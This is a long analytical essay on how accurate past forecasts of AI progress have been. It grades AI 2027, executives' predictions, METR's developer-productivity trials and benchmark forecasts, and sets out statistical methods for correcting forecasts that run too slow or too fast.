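Anyone who responded to the panels' underestimates by assuming faster progress everywhere would have done badly on some questions. For example, experts predicted that AI would speed up experienced programmers in early 2025, but it slowed them down.

### Grading AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They included many numbers in the scenario so they could later check it against events. In February 2026 their organisation, AI Futures Project, summarised the comparison as a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress has matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means it has been half as fast.

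The scenario predicted that an AI company would be valued at $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI had reached that valuation by October, six months after publication, so on this measure progress ran at about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

Averaged over categories of prediction, the multiplier was about 0.65. The mean over individual predictions was 0.75 and the median was 0.84, though the graders consider both worse indicators. In July 2026 they raised the headline figure to about 0.75 on preliminary data, and in August to between 0.7 and 0.9. Part of the August rise may come from dropping the oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were among the scenario's worst misses.

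In the scenario, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by a multiplier of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. A multiplier of 0.75 gives about August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume that the multiplier stays constant. AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this it moved the 0.65 dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

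A multiplier below 1 shows that the scenario was too fast, but not that its authors' forecasts were, because 2027 was their most likely year, not their median. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The adjusted date of mid-2028 is earlier than both, so their own grading suggested that their medians were, if anything, too late. A grader who mistook 2027 for their median would instead tell them to forecast later dates.

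Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. Both changed because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected.

In November 2026 one important measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress, overtook the scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration was under 4% even in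 their most aggressive model. All of these forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

This reversal is based on little public evidence. The factor of 1.7 is roughly 2 to the power 0.8, and both of those numbers are METR's estimates. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3, which would put the factor between 1.2 and 2.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range. Even so, it would be premature to cite AI 2027 as a forecast that failed by being too fast.

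### A model whose errors made the date earlier

AI 2027 came with a model of when AI would outperform an AI company's best programmers. In June 2025 a critic published a long examination of its code. The main target was a curve that the modellers thought about 40% to 45% likely to be right, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an endless series of doublings takes

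4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years whatever its starting value, and on the same day whether it starts at a nanosecond or an hour.

The critic also ran the model backwards, which implied that AI progress was already about two thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the modellers had put the help from AI at only 3% to 30%. A widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model. It made the forecast look more precise than it was and made actual AI progress look slow by comparison. AI Futures Project later found that time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the graphed curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario.

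More generally, the critic objected that METR had published only 11 data points, and drew six curves that arguably all fit them. The curves' dates for the arrival of superhuman programming ranged from within a year to never.

The modellers paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing the error in how the model handled AI's help with research made the forecast date nine months later. Together with other corrections and improvements, this moved Lifland's median date for superhuman programming in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

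They defended the accelerating curve and later said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have no upper limit to its time horizon, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially if such a system is possible. They also argued that going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task may require several new skills, while going from a 1,000-year project to a 2,000-year one requires few. They responded to criticism of the thin data by saying that people have to plan around some date, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

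The defence gives a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't justify the 10% or acceleration that starts now. On those points the critic was right, and the model added little to its authors' own judgement. That didn't mean the date was wrong. Lifland had distrusted the model enough to give 2030 as his own median, while the model gave late 2028. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but by November he expected an even more demanding milestone in 2027.

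The corrections mostly pushed the date later. Someone who checked this model only for cautious assumptions would have missed more than two years of error.

### Deadlines set by company leaders

Company leaders were the main group that expected too much. Todd suggests that what they say will happen in six months takes six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they say. The table applies this rule to five well-known predictions by Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google.

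| Prediction | Made | Deadline | Latest date under the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | End of 2020 | April 2024 | Missed by years. Paid rides began in June 2025 with a small fleet |
| Musk: AI "smarter than any single human" | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-2029 | Mostly false at the deadline |
| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | Largely true in programming, late elsewhere |
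| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | September 2026 | False at the deadline |
| Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians | July 2025 | July 2026 | July 2028 | Arguably true by September 2026 |

Whether some of these forecasts came true depends on which kind of agent the speaker meant. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. AI Futures Project notes that general-purpose agents such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, struggled to attract wide use. But Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion a year by spring 2026.

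Whether Amodei's prediction was right depends even more on its wording. In February 2026, Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes that programmers submitted to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That figure leaves out code from other AI tools and AI-written code submitted under people's own names, but 90% of all code was clearly a long way off. Amodei may have meant code at companies like Anthropic, where the share was surely much higher. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction as false "in the relevant sense" and adds that the number of lines is a poor measure.

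Schmidt's forecasts were the most accurate. About 14 months after he made his forecast about mathematicians, which the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy", OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize Problem.

Todd's rule fits Schmidt's prediction and, on a generous reading, Altman's. It fails badly for robotaxis, which needed better AI but also permission to operate on public roads and a very low rate of dangerous mistakes. That may be an unfair test, because the prediction about cars is older and Todd proposed the rule for the past 18 months of AI progress. But the rule could hardly have failed over those 18 months, because it allows three years for something promised within one, and only promises of six months or less could have broken it by now. The rule is a sensible way to discount a short deadline from an AI company, but nobody has yet tested it on long ones.

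Predictions that become famous are also a biased sample. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that *2025 in AI predictions* grades, nine overestimated AI progress and one underestimated it. One of the nine was a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the best system reached 37.2%. *2025 in AI predictions* notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect a lot from AI. The nine misses are therefore a good reason to distrust striking predictions, but they are weak evidence of what most forecasters believed.

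### The programmers who slowed down

The best evidence that experts can expect too much of AI comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the experimenters randomly decided whether to allow AI tools on each one. Listing the tasks first mattered because a programmer who splits work into smaller pieces when using AI can seem to get more done.

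| | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by the programmers | 76 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The work took almost twice as long as either group of experts had forecast, even though the experts knew the design of the trial and could earn up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. AI slowed the programmers down, but afterward they still believed it had sped them up. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, though, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

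Becker and colleagues found that several features of the setting probably contributed. The programmers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the AI tools lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. In early trials, an AI agent working alone could often get the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Benchmarks usually check only whether the code works, which is one reason a forecast based on benchmark scores can overestimate how useful AI is.

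The result soon became outdated. The trial used tools from February to June 2025, and the 95% interval around the 19% slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers in August 2025 (METR 2026). Ten who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

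Neither speed-up is clearly different from zero, and METR thinks both are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI even less attractive. So the people and tasks that AI helps most were probably missing from the data.

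Asking people directly avoids this problem but brings back the one the first trial exposed. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported a survey in which the median respondent said AI tools made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Respondents estimated that in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown, the tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. The survey respondents and trial participants were different people answering different questions, so the two results don't contradict each other outright. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

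Forecasts of productivity in this setting were much too high for early 2025, but they may no longer be. An expert who learned from the trial to expect no benefit from AI might have been too pessimistic by 2026.

### Jobs, growth and public concern

Large effects on employment and economic growth haven't appeared, and Todd says most forecasters, Todd included, didn't expect them by now. The forecasts that ran too fast came from individuals. One popular commentator on X wrote in 2025 that with six more months of improvement, an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought AI capable of causing billions of dollars of damage or hundreds of deaths would arrive, seemingly that year. *2025 in AI predictions* judges the first prediction false and the second probably false.

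The majority's success is weak evidence about the future, because someone who expects mass unemployment in 2030 and someone who never expects it would both have forecast little change by 2026. Most of the serious predictions of rapid growth or widespread job losses are for 2028 or later, so nobody can score them yet.

Forecasters have also expected the public to become worried about AI sooner than it did. This was the AI Digest respondents' largest error, and the AI 2027 team counts it as their biggest miss too, though they wonder whether they chose a bad measure. Both forecasts used a poll in which people name the country's most important problem, and a person can be much more worried about AI than a year ago and still name the cost of living.

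### Cotra's forecasts for 2025

In her answers to the AI Digest survey, Ajeya Cotra overestimated scores on most benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. She explains on Planned Obsolescence that the exception among the benchmarks was FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3's score. She also slightly overestimated public concern.

She forecast revenue of $17 billion, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. She had expected revenue to grow nearly fourfold, which would give about $24 billion from the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion. That adjustment reduces her error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 1.3.

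The remaining error is in the growth rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. Cotra had expected growth to speed up, but by less than it did.

An error makes her revenue forecast for 2026 even lower. She gave a median of $110 billion and described it as about a fivefold increase, in line with her estimate for 2025. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would be about $152 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion by July, so the larger figure will probably be closer.

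Most of Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high, but lowering all her forecasts in response would have made her revenue forecast worse. It would have made her benchmark forecasts worse too, because she soon judged her time-horizon forecast for 2026 much too low. Her errors on benchmarks changed direction within a year, though her errors on revenue seem not to have.

### Past errors by type of question

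The table combines these results with those from panels and surveys. "Too slow" means forecasters expected less than happened, and "too fast" means they expected more.

| Type of question | Direction of past error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Mostly too slow, but mixed for 2025, when AI 2027 and Cotra were too fast on several | Moderate. There are many questions, but a single new model can move several scores at once |
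| Mathematics | Too slow, sometimes by decades | Fairly strong. The error recurs in surveys and panels from 2016 to 2025, though some forecasters overshot after OpenAI's o3 |
| Revenue | Too slow. By September 2026 even AI 2027's figure of $38 billion for the largest company was well below Anthropic's $65 billion | Moderate. It covers two years and a few companies, and outdated starting figures explain much of the miss for 2025 |
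| Productivity | Too fast in early 2025, unclear since | Weak. It comes from one trial of 16 programmers, and the follow-up probably understates the benefit |
| Social effects | Too fast on public concern and in some famous predictions about jobs. Most forecasters have been right so far about employment and growth | Weak. Few questions have resolved, and the largest predicted effects are still years away |

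## Correcting the reasoning that makes forecasts too slow

Several forecasts of AI benchmark scores and revenue were too low because of errors that are easy to spot in the forecaster's written reasoning, long before the outcome is known. Correcting these errors makes a forecast more accurate without deliberately shifting it towards faster progress.

### Extending scores in a straight line

Suppose the best score on a hard benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who assumes it will keep gaining two points every half-year predicts 12% two years later. Early gains on a hard benchmark look tiny in points, so any rationale that counts points per year is worth rechecking. Extrapolating the odds is usually better. A score of 4% means odds of 4 to 96, or 0.042. If the odds keep doubling every six months, they reach 0.67 after two years, which is a score of 40%.

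| Time after the 4% score | Straight line | Odds double every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 8% |
| 1 year | 8% | 14% |
| 2 years | 12% | 40% |
| 3 years | 16% | 73% |

After six months the two methods differ by only two points, so the next result won't reveal which one is right.

If odds double at a steady rate, they form a straight line when plotted as log-odds and an S-shaped curve when plotted as percentages. Some evidence supports this shape. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found that two general measures of AI ability had risen almost linearly with release date. They then used S-shaped curves to convert ability into benchmark scores.

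The method is unreliable when scores are very low. On a benchmark of 100 problems, scores of 2% and 4% mean two and four solved problems. If the earlier system had solved three, the same calculation would give 12% after two years, no more than the straight line. A forecaster should fit the slope to several scores, or take it from a similar benchmark with a longer history.

Extrapolating the odds of a correct answer also fails near a benchmark's ceiling. If a tenth of the problems are faulty, scores will stall at around 90%, and the forecaster should instead extrapolate the ratio of the score to the gap between the score and 90%. Starting from a score of 72%, doubling the ordinary odds twice gives 91%, while doubling the adjusted ratio twice gives 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, some AI Digest respondents reasoned that scores were on the steep part of the curve and would soon reach about 90%,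 and the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and found that the models it had run could together solve 87%. It doubts that faulty problems alone explain why the best score stopped at about 81%, so even a forecaster who knew the ceiling would have needed a wide range.

Benchmarks tend to reach their ceilings within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so longer forecasts benefit from a scale that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

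### Averaging an old trend with a new one

Epoch AI reports that the best score on that index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizons also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capabilities and checking how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures (the index, time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models had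 only five attempts and no outside tools on these tasks, and there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Todd's early forecasts fell between the old and new rates and gave too little weight to further acceleration. Todd says that forecasts made after correcting these errors in late 2025 were more accurate. A phrase such as "somewhere between the long-run and the recent rate" in a forecast's rationale is a sign of the first error.

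Ajeya Cotra's median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 had this problem too. Planned Obsolescence explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised the figure because recent growth might be faster. At the time, METR's data gave a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record and 165 days since 2023. Starting from 4.8 hours in November 2025, these imply about 20 and 26 hours, on either side of her median. Two weeks later, METR (2026) published results from a revised set of tasks, which cut the estimated recent doubling time to 131 days. That implies about 40 hours, her 80th percentile.

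A forecaster can treat the rates as separate scenarios and give each a probability, instead of averaging them. Here is an example for a time horizon that starts at 10 hours.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old trend | 200 days | 35 hours | 15% |
| Recent trend continues | 130 days | 70 hours | 70% |
| Further acceleration | 90 days | 166 hours | 15% |

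The 70% comes from the trend's age. Under the crude rule for trends of unknown cause, a trend that began in April 2024 had about a 73% chance in December 2026 of lasting another year. Without other evidence, the forecaster rounds this to 70% and splits the remaining 30% evenly between the other two scenarios. The median is then about 70 hours, whereas averaging the old and recent trends would give about 50. For a forecast ten years ahead, the same rule gives the trend only a 21% chance of continuing, so the other two scenarios should get most of the probability.

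New results should change these probabilities. For example, METR might measure a horizon of 41 hours after six months, with such measurements typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The old trend implied 19 hours, continuation 26 and acceleration 41. Multiplying each scenario's probability by the likelihood of the measurement under that scenario, then rescaling to 100%, lowers the probability of the old trend to 4%, leaves continuation at 69% and nearly doubles acceleration to 27%. One noisy measurement shouldn't determine which scenario forecasters accept.

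Evidence about causes can also shift the starting probabilities. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes a case for slower growth, proposing that the underlying language models had already plateaued and that the burst of progress from adding reasoning will level off too. The paper still treats continued exponential growth as plausible. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, so Anthropic seems to have doubled a rate that was already fast.

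Forecasters can also expect too much acceleration. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. Horizons did grow faster, doubling about every 135 days instead of the historical 210, but there was no very large jump.

### Starting from an old number

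If time horizons double every 131 days, treating a three-month-old figure as current makes every later value in the forecast too low by a factor of 1.6, and treating a six-month-old figure as current makes it too low by a factor of 2.6. A starting figure without a date is a sign of this error. Forecasters can correct it by starting from the newest result or, if there is nothing newer, by extending the old figure to the present before forecasting from it.

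The AI Digest survey gave respondents starting figures that were too low for revenue, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Verified, it first listed a best score of 55%, which its organisers raised to 71.7% several weeks later, after OpenAI announced o3. Some of the slower forecasts started from the old figure. The difference is 0.73 in log-odds, slightly more than a doubling of the odds. But the median forecast was still too high, so correcting the starting figure alone would have made it less accurate. A forecaster who finds one error should therefore look for others before publishing a corrected number. On revenue, for example, Epoch AI found that many respondents had also expected too little growth, a doubling or tripling within the year.

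A recent figure can be hard to compare with older ones if it comes from a different version of the test. Costa compared seven AI systems' time horizons on METR's old and revised tasks. On a logarithmic scale, differences between systems were about 1.2 times as large on the revised tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A tenfold gap between two systems on the old tasks would be about sixteenfold on the revised ones. Anyone who combines old and new results could mistake part of this change for faster progress.

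### Calling a task hard

Some AI Digest respondents cited Cybench's difficulty instead of extending its trend, and Epoch AI couldn't tell how they had turned this into a number. A low score already reflects how hard a benchmark is. If AI solves 4% of the problems, a forecaster should lower the growth rate only with a reason to expect the methods that solved the first 4% to fail on the rest. Difficulty alone isn't such a reason, because the benchmark was just as hard while the score was rising. A forecaster could justify a lower rate by identifying a skill that the remaining problems require and showing that AI systems have made little progress on it.

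On RE-Bench, respondents who forecast a score below 0.9 gave little justification, with remarks such as "this was a naive guess". Those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, and the actual score of 1.13 fell in that range.

Extending a trend would not have prevented most of the Cybench error, though. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used a trend to forecast a score of 66% for January 2026, only four points above the survey's median. Using their forecast instead would have reduced the survey's error by only about 17% in log-odds. Their trend rose too slowly, perhaps because it mostly reflected systems from before reasoning models became widespread.

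Forecasters can also focus on a harder task than the question requires. OpenAI was to raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks if a model either enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many AI Digest respondents argued that developing a new kind of threat would be difficult. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but GPT-5.2 seems to have met the condition about helping someone with basic training. When a question can resolve yes in several ways, forecasters should estimate the chance of each, starting with the easiest.

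### Using one value where a range is needed

In the time-horizon example, the chance that AI passes 100 hours within a year is 27% across all the scenarios, if the result within each one typically varies by a factor of 1.5. A forecaster who considers only the most likely growth rate gets 70 hours and might wrongly rule this out. Including every scenario doesn't automatically favour faster progress, since the same calculation gives a 26% chance of falling short of 50 hours.

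The sign of reasoning that makes forecasts too slow is a model that produces a date but no probabilities. Bio Anchors' fixed growth rates were one example. In METR (2026), a main author on METR's time-horizon study notes that AI Futures Project's model depends heavily on how quickly each doubling of the horizon becomes easier. Changing this input can move the arrival of fully automated programming from 2028 to 2050.

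### Comparing a forecast with two simple rules

Before settling on a forecast, it helps to write down two simple ones, one that assumes no change and one that extends the trend. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk failed to beat these two rules. For the time-horizon example, the record might read: "With no change, the time horizon would be 10 hours. If the trend since 2024 continues, it would be 70 hours. I forecast 55 hours because a chip shortage will probably delay the next large training run by six weeks."

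A reader can check whether this reason is true and whether it justifies the size of the adjustment. At a doubling time of 130 days, a six-week delay lowers 70 hours to about 56, so the adjustment is about right. Neither "to be conservative" nor "AI is moving fast", given as a reason to forecast 100 hours, would pass this check. The record should also include the dates used to fit the trend, because otherwise a forecaster could see the results and then choose whichever doubling time, 196 days or 131, better supports their forecast.

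### Testing a method on past data

To backtest a method, a forecaster picks an earlier date, makes forecasts using only the data available then, and compares them with what happened next. Repeating this from later dates gives several measurements of the method's error instead of one. The forecaster must also choose the method's settings using only the earlier data, or hindsight will make the method look better than it is.

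Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after. Some methods predicted scores directly from a model's release date or the computation used to train it. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating based on people's preferences between chatbot answers or a summary of scores on other benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the best models of their time, as the square root of the average squared error.

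| How the method reached a benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Through the chatbot rating | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Through the summary of other benchmarks | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" based its forecasts on release date and chatbot rating, because this method did almost as well as the best one and the ratings were public for nearly all leading models. For agents tuned to get the most out of a model, it predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, about six points above the actual score. Its 66% forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low, an error 1.7 times the method's typical error in the backtest.

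The backtest gave little warning of the Cybench miss. It used different benchmarks, and few of the models were the best of their time, so the error estimates were noisy. It also couldn't test how well the method would work if developers changed how they improve AI. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the extra computation that newer systems use while answering, and that it "might thus be too conservative", but they hadn't estimated by how much.

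Squaring the errors also hides which way they went, so anyone looking for a slow bias should report the average signed error as well.

### Can time horizons support a forecast?

Critics have objected to both the measurements behind METR's time-horizon graph and its use for prediction. The graph's scale is based on how long skilled people take to complete software and research tasks.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call this scale arbitrary. They argue that one could put together a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks on which GPT-4 had a horizon of 30 seconds, and another on which it had a horizon of 20 minutes. They conclude that nobody can meaningfully use the graph to make predictions, especially outside software.

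Witkin's *Against the METR graph* focuses on METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. METR recruited people mostly through its employees' professional networks, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewarded slow work despite bonuses for speed. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the recruits on problems from METR's own code. About a third of the groups of tasks Witkin checked had public solutions, which AI systems may have seen in training.

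These are good reasons to distrust claims like "AI can do five-hour tasks", but they matter less for the growth rate. If every human time is ten times too long, the true horizon is a tenth of the published one, but the doubling time is unchanged. At 131 days per doubling, AI would reach any given horizon about 14 months later than the graph shows.

Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, because experts may save the most time on long tasks. This would make real growth slower than measured growth. Suppose METR timed the shortest tasks correctly but overstated the longest tenfold, with the error growing steadily across task lengths spanning a factor of 10,000. The true doubling time would then be 175 days instead of 131, a substantial correction, but growth would still be exponential.

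*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this criticism. Witkin had expected the uncertainty about how long tasks take people to be enormous, but including it widened the margins of error on time horizons by only 14% and changed doubling times by less than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's method can also understate AI's abilities. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. METR's author also concedes that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimates, so METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025.

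Some of the 2024 acceleration in AI time horizons may reflect the uneven difficulty of the tasks used to measure them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so later systems had to pass through this easier range. But Epoch AI's index, which doesn't use human times, also sped up in 2024, so uneven task difficulty can't easily explain the whole acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

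METR's original study reported a doubling time of about seven months, which implies growth of 2.4 times over nine months. In the nine months after publication, time horizons grew about sixfold, so extrapolating the original trend would have predicted too little progress. This doesn't resolve Marcus and Davis's doubts about what the scale means for other work, and exact values have become less reliable as fewer test tasks remain that AI systems can't do. METR (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

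Extending a past trend can work for AI even though it fails for share prices. Traders buy or sell as soon as they notice a predictable rise in a share price, which tends to remove it. Nothing similar stops benchmark scores from rising predictably. The possibility that a past trend won't continue is still a good reason to doubt long forecasts.

Knowing the cause also helps a forecaster judge which tasks the trend applies to. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot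 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that AI was weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A forecaster asked when AI will be able to choose good research projects therefore shouldn't assume that the doubling time for programming applies. But the forecaster would also need a reason beyond METR's result to predict that AI will still produce no useful designs next year.

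## Adjusting a forecast by its past errors

A forecaster can start from the newest score, extrapolate the odds, give each growth rate a probability, and still find a year later that most outcomes were above the median forecasts. If nobody can find another error in the reasoning, the forecaster can add part of the average past error to the next forecast.

The past errors have to come from the repaired method, either from real forecasts or from a backtest, because errors from before the repair partly measure mistakes the forecaster no longer makes. The old questions also have to resemble the new one. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern about AI, so their average error across both topics would be useless for correcting either forecast.

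The right correction also depends on how far ahead a forecast looks. Suppose one-year forecasts were too low by 0.27 in log-odds. If the forecaster assumed too slow a growth rate, two-year forecasts made the same way would be too low by about 0.54. If the forecaster used an outdated starting score, the two-year forecasts would still be too low by 0.27. Someone who doesn't know the cause should only correct forecasts that look about as far ahead as the old ones did.

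### Adding part of the average error

A simple correction adds w times the average past error, where

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Here n is the number of independent questions, σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and τ is the size of bias that the forecaster thought plausible before looking at the record. The formula assumes that the bias comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation τ. The average error equals this bias plus random error with variance σ²/n. The best estimate of the bias is a weighted average of zero, with weight 1/τ², and the average error, with weight n/σ². This equals w times the average error, where w is close to 0 if there are few questions or σ is large, and approaches 1 as the record grows.

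The four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey can show the arithmetic, although forecasters could have avoided some of those errors by repairing their reasoning. The average error was +0.27 and the scatter was 0.68. Better models tend to raise all the scores together, so the four benchmarks may count as only two independent questions. That would be right if each pair of errors had a correlation of one third. Let τ be 0.5, which means that the forecaster sees about a two-thirds chance that the bias is smaller than the gap between 50% and 62%. Then

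w = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.4624/2) = 0.52,

and the correction is 0.52 × 0.27 = 0.14. A new forecast of 60% has log-odds of 0.41. Adding 0.14 gives 0.55, or 63%.

| Correction | Amount added in log-odds | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% |
| Partial, counting two independent questions | 0.14 | 63% |
| Partial, counting four | 0.18 | 64% |
| The whole average error | 0.27 | 66% |
| The whole of the largest miss, on Cybench | 1.03 | 81% |

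The choice of τ is a judgement, but it doesn't change the answer much. Halving it gives 61% and doubling it gives 65%.

Using the largest miss is a serious mistake, because luck alone produces large misses. If unbiased forecasts have errors with a scatter of 0.68, the highest of four independent errors will average +0.70. A forecaster who relies on the largest miss will therefore see a large bias even where none exists. On the survey's own questions, adding 1.03 would have raised the SWE-bench Verified forecast from 88% to 95%, and the FrontierMath forecast from 40% to 65%. The SWE-bench Verified result was 80.9%, and Epoch AI gives the FrontierMath result as 40.7%.

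A forecaster can also test the partial correction on old data, by correcting the forecast for each benchmark by part of the average error on the other three. For the AI Digest survey, this makes the forecasts slightly worse, raising the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 0.65 to 0.70. Correcting by the whole average raises it to 0.79. Four benchmarks are too few to reject the correction, but they give no evidence that it helps, so they justify a move of at most about three points.

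### Uplifts from past projects

The British government has long adjusted forecasts for past errors. Its guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book* (2026), tells officials to raise their estimates of costs and durations and lower their estimates of benefits, based on the average errors in earlier forecasts. Officials should reduce these adjustments as they deal with a project's specific risks. They also estimate a contingency for the remaining risk, but typically don't give that money to the project.

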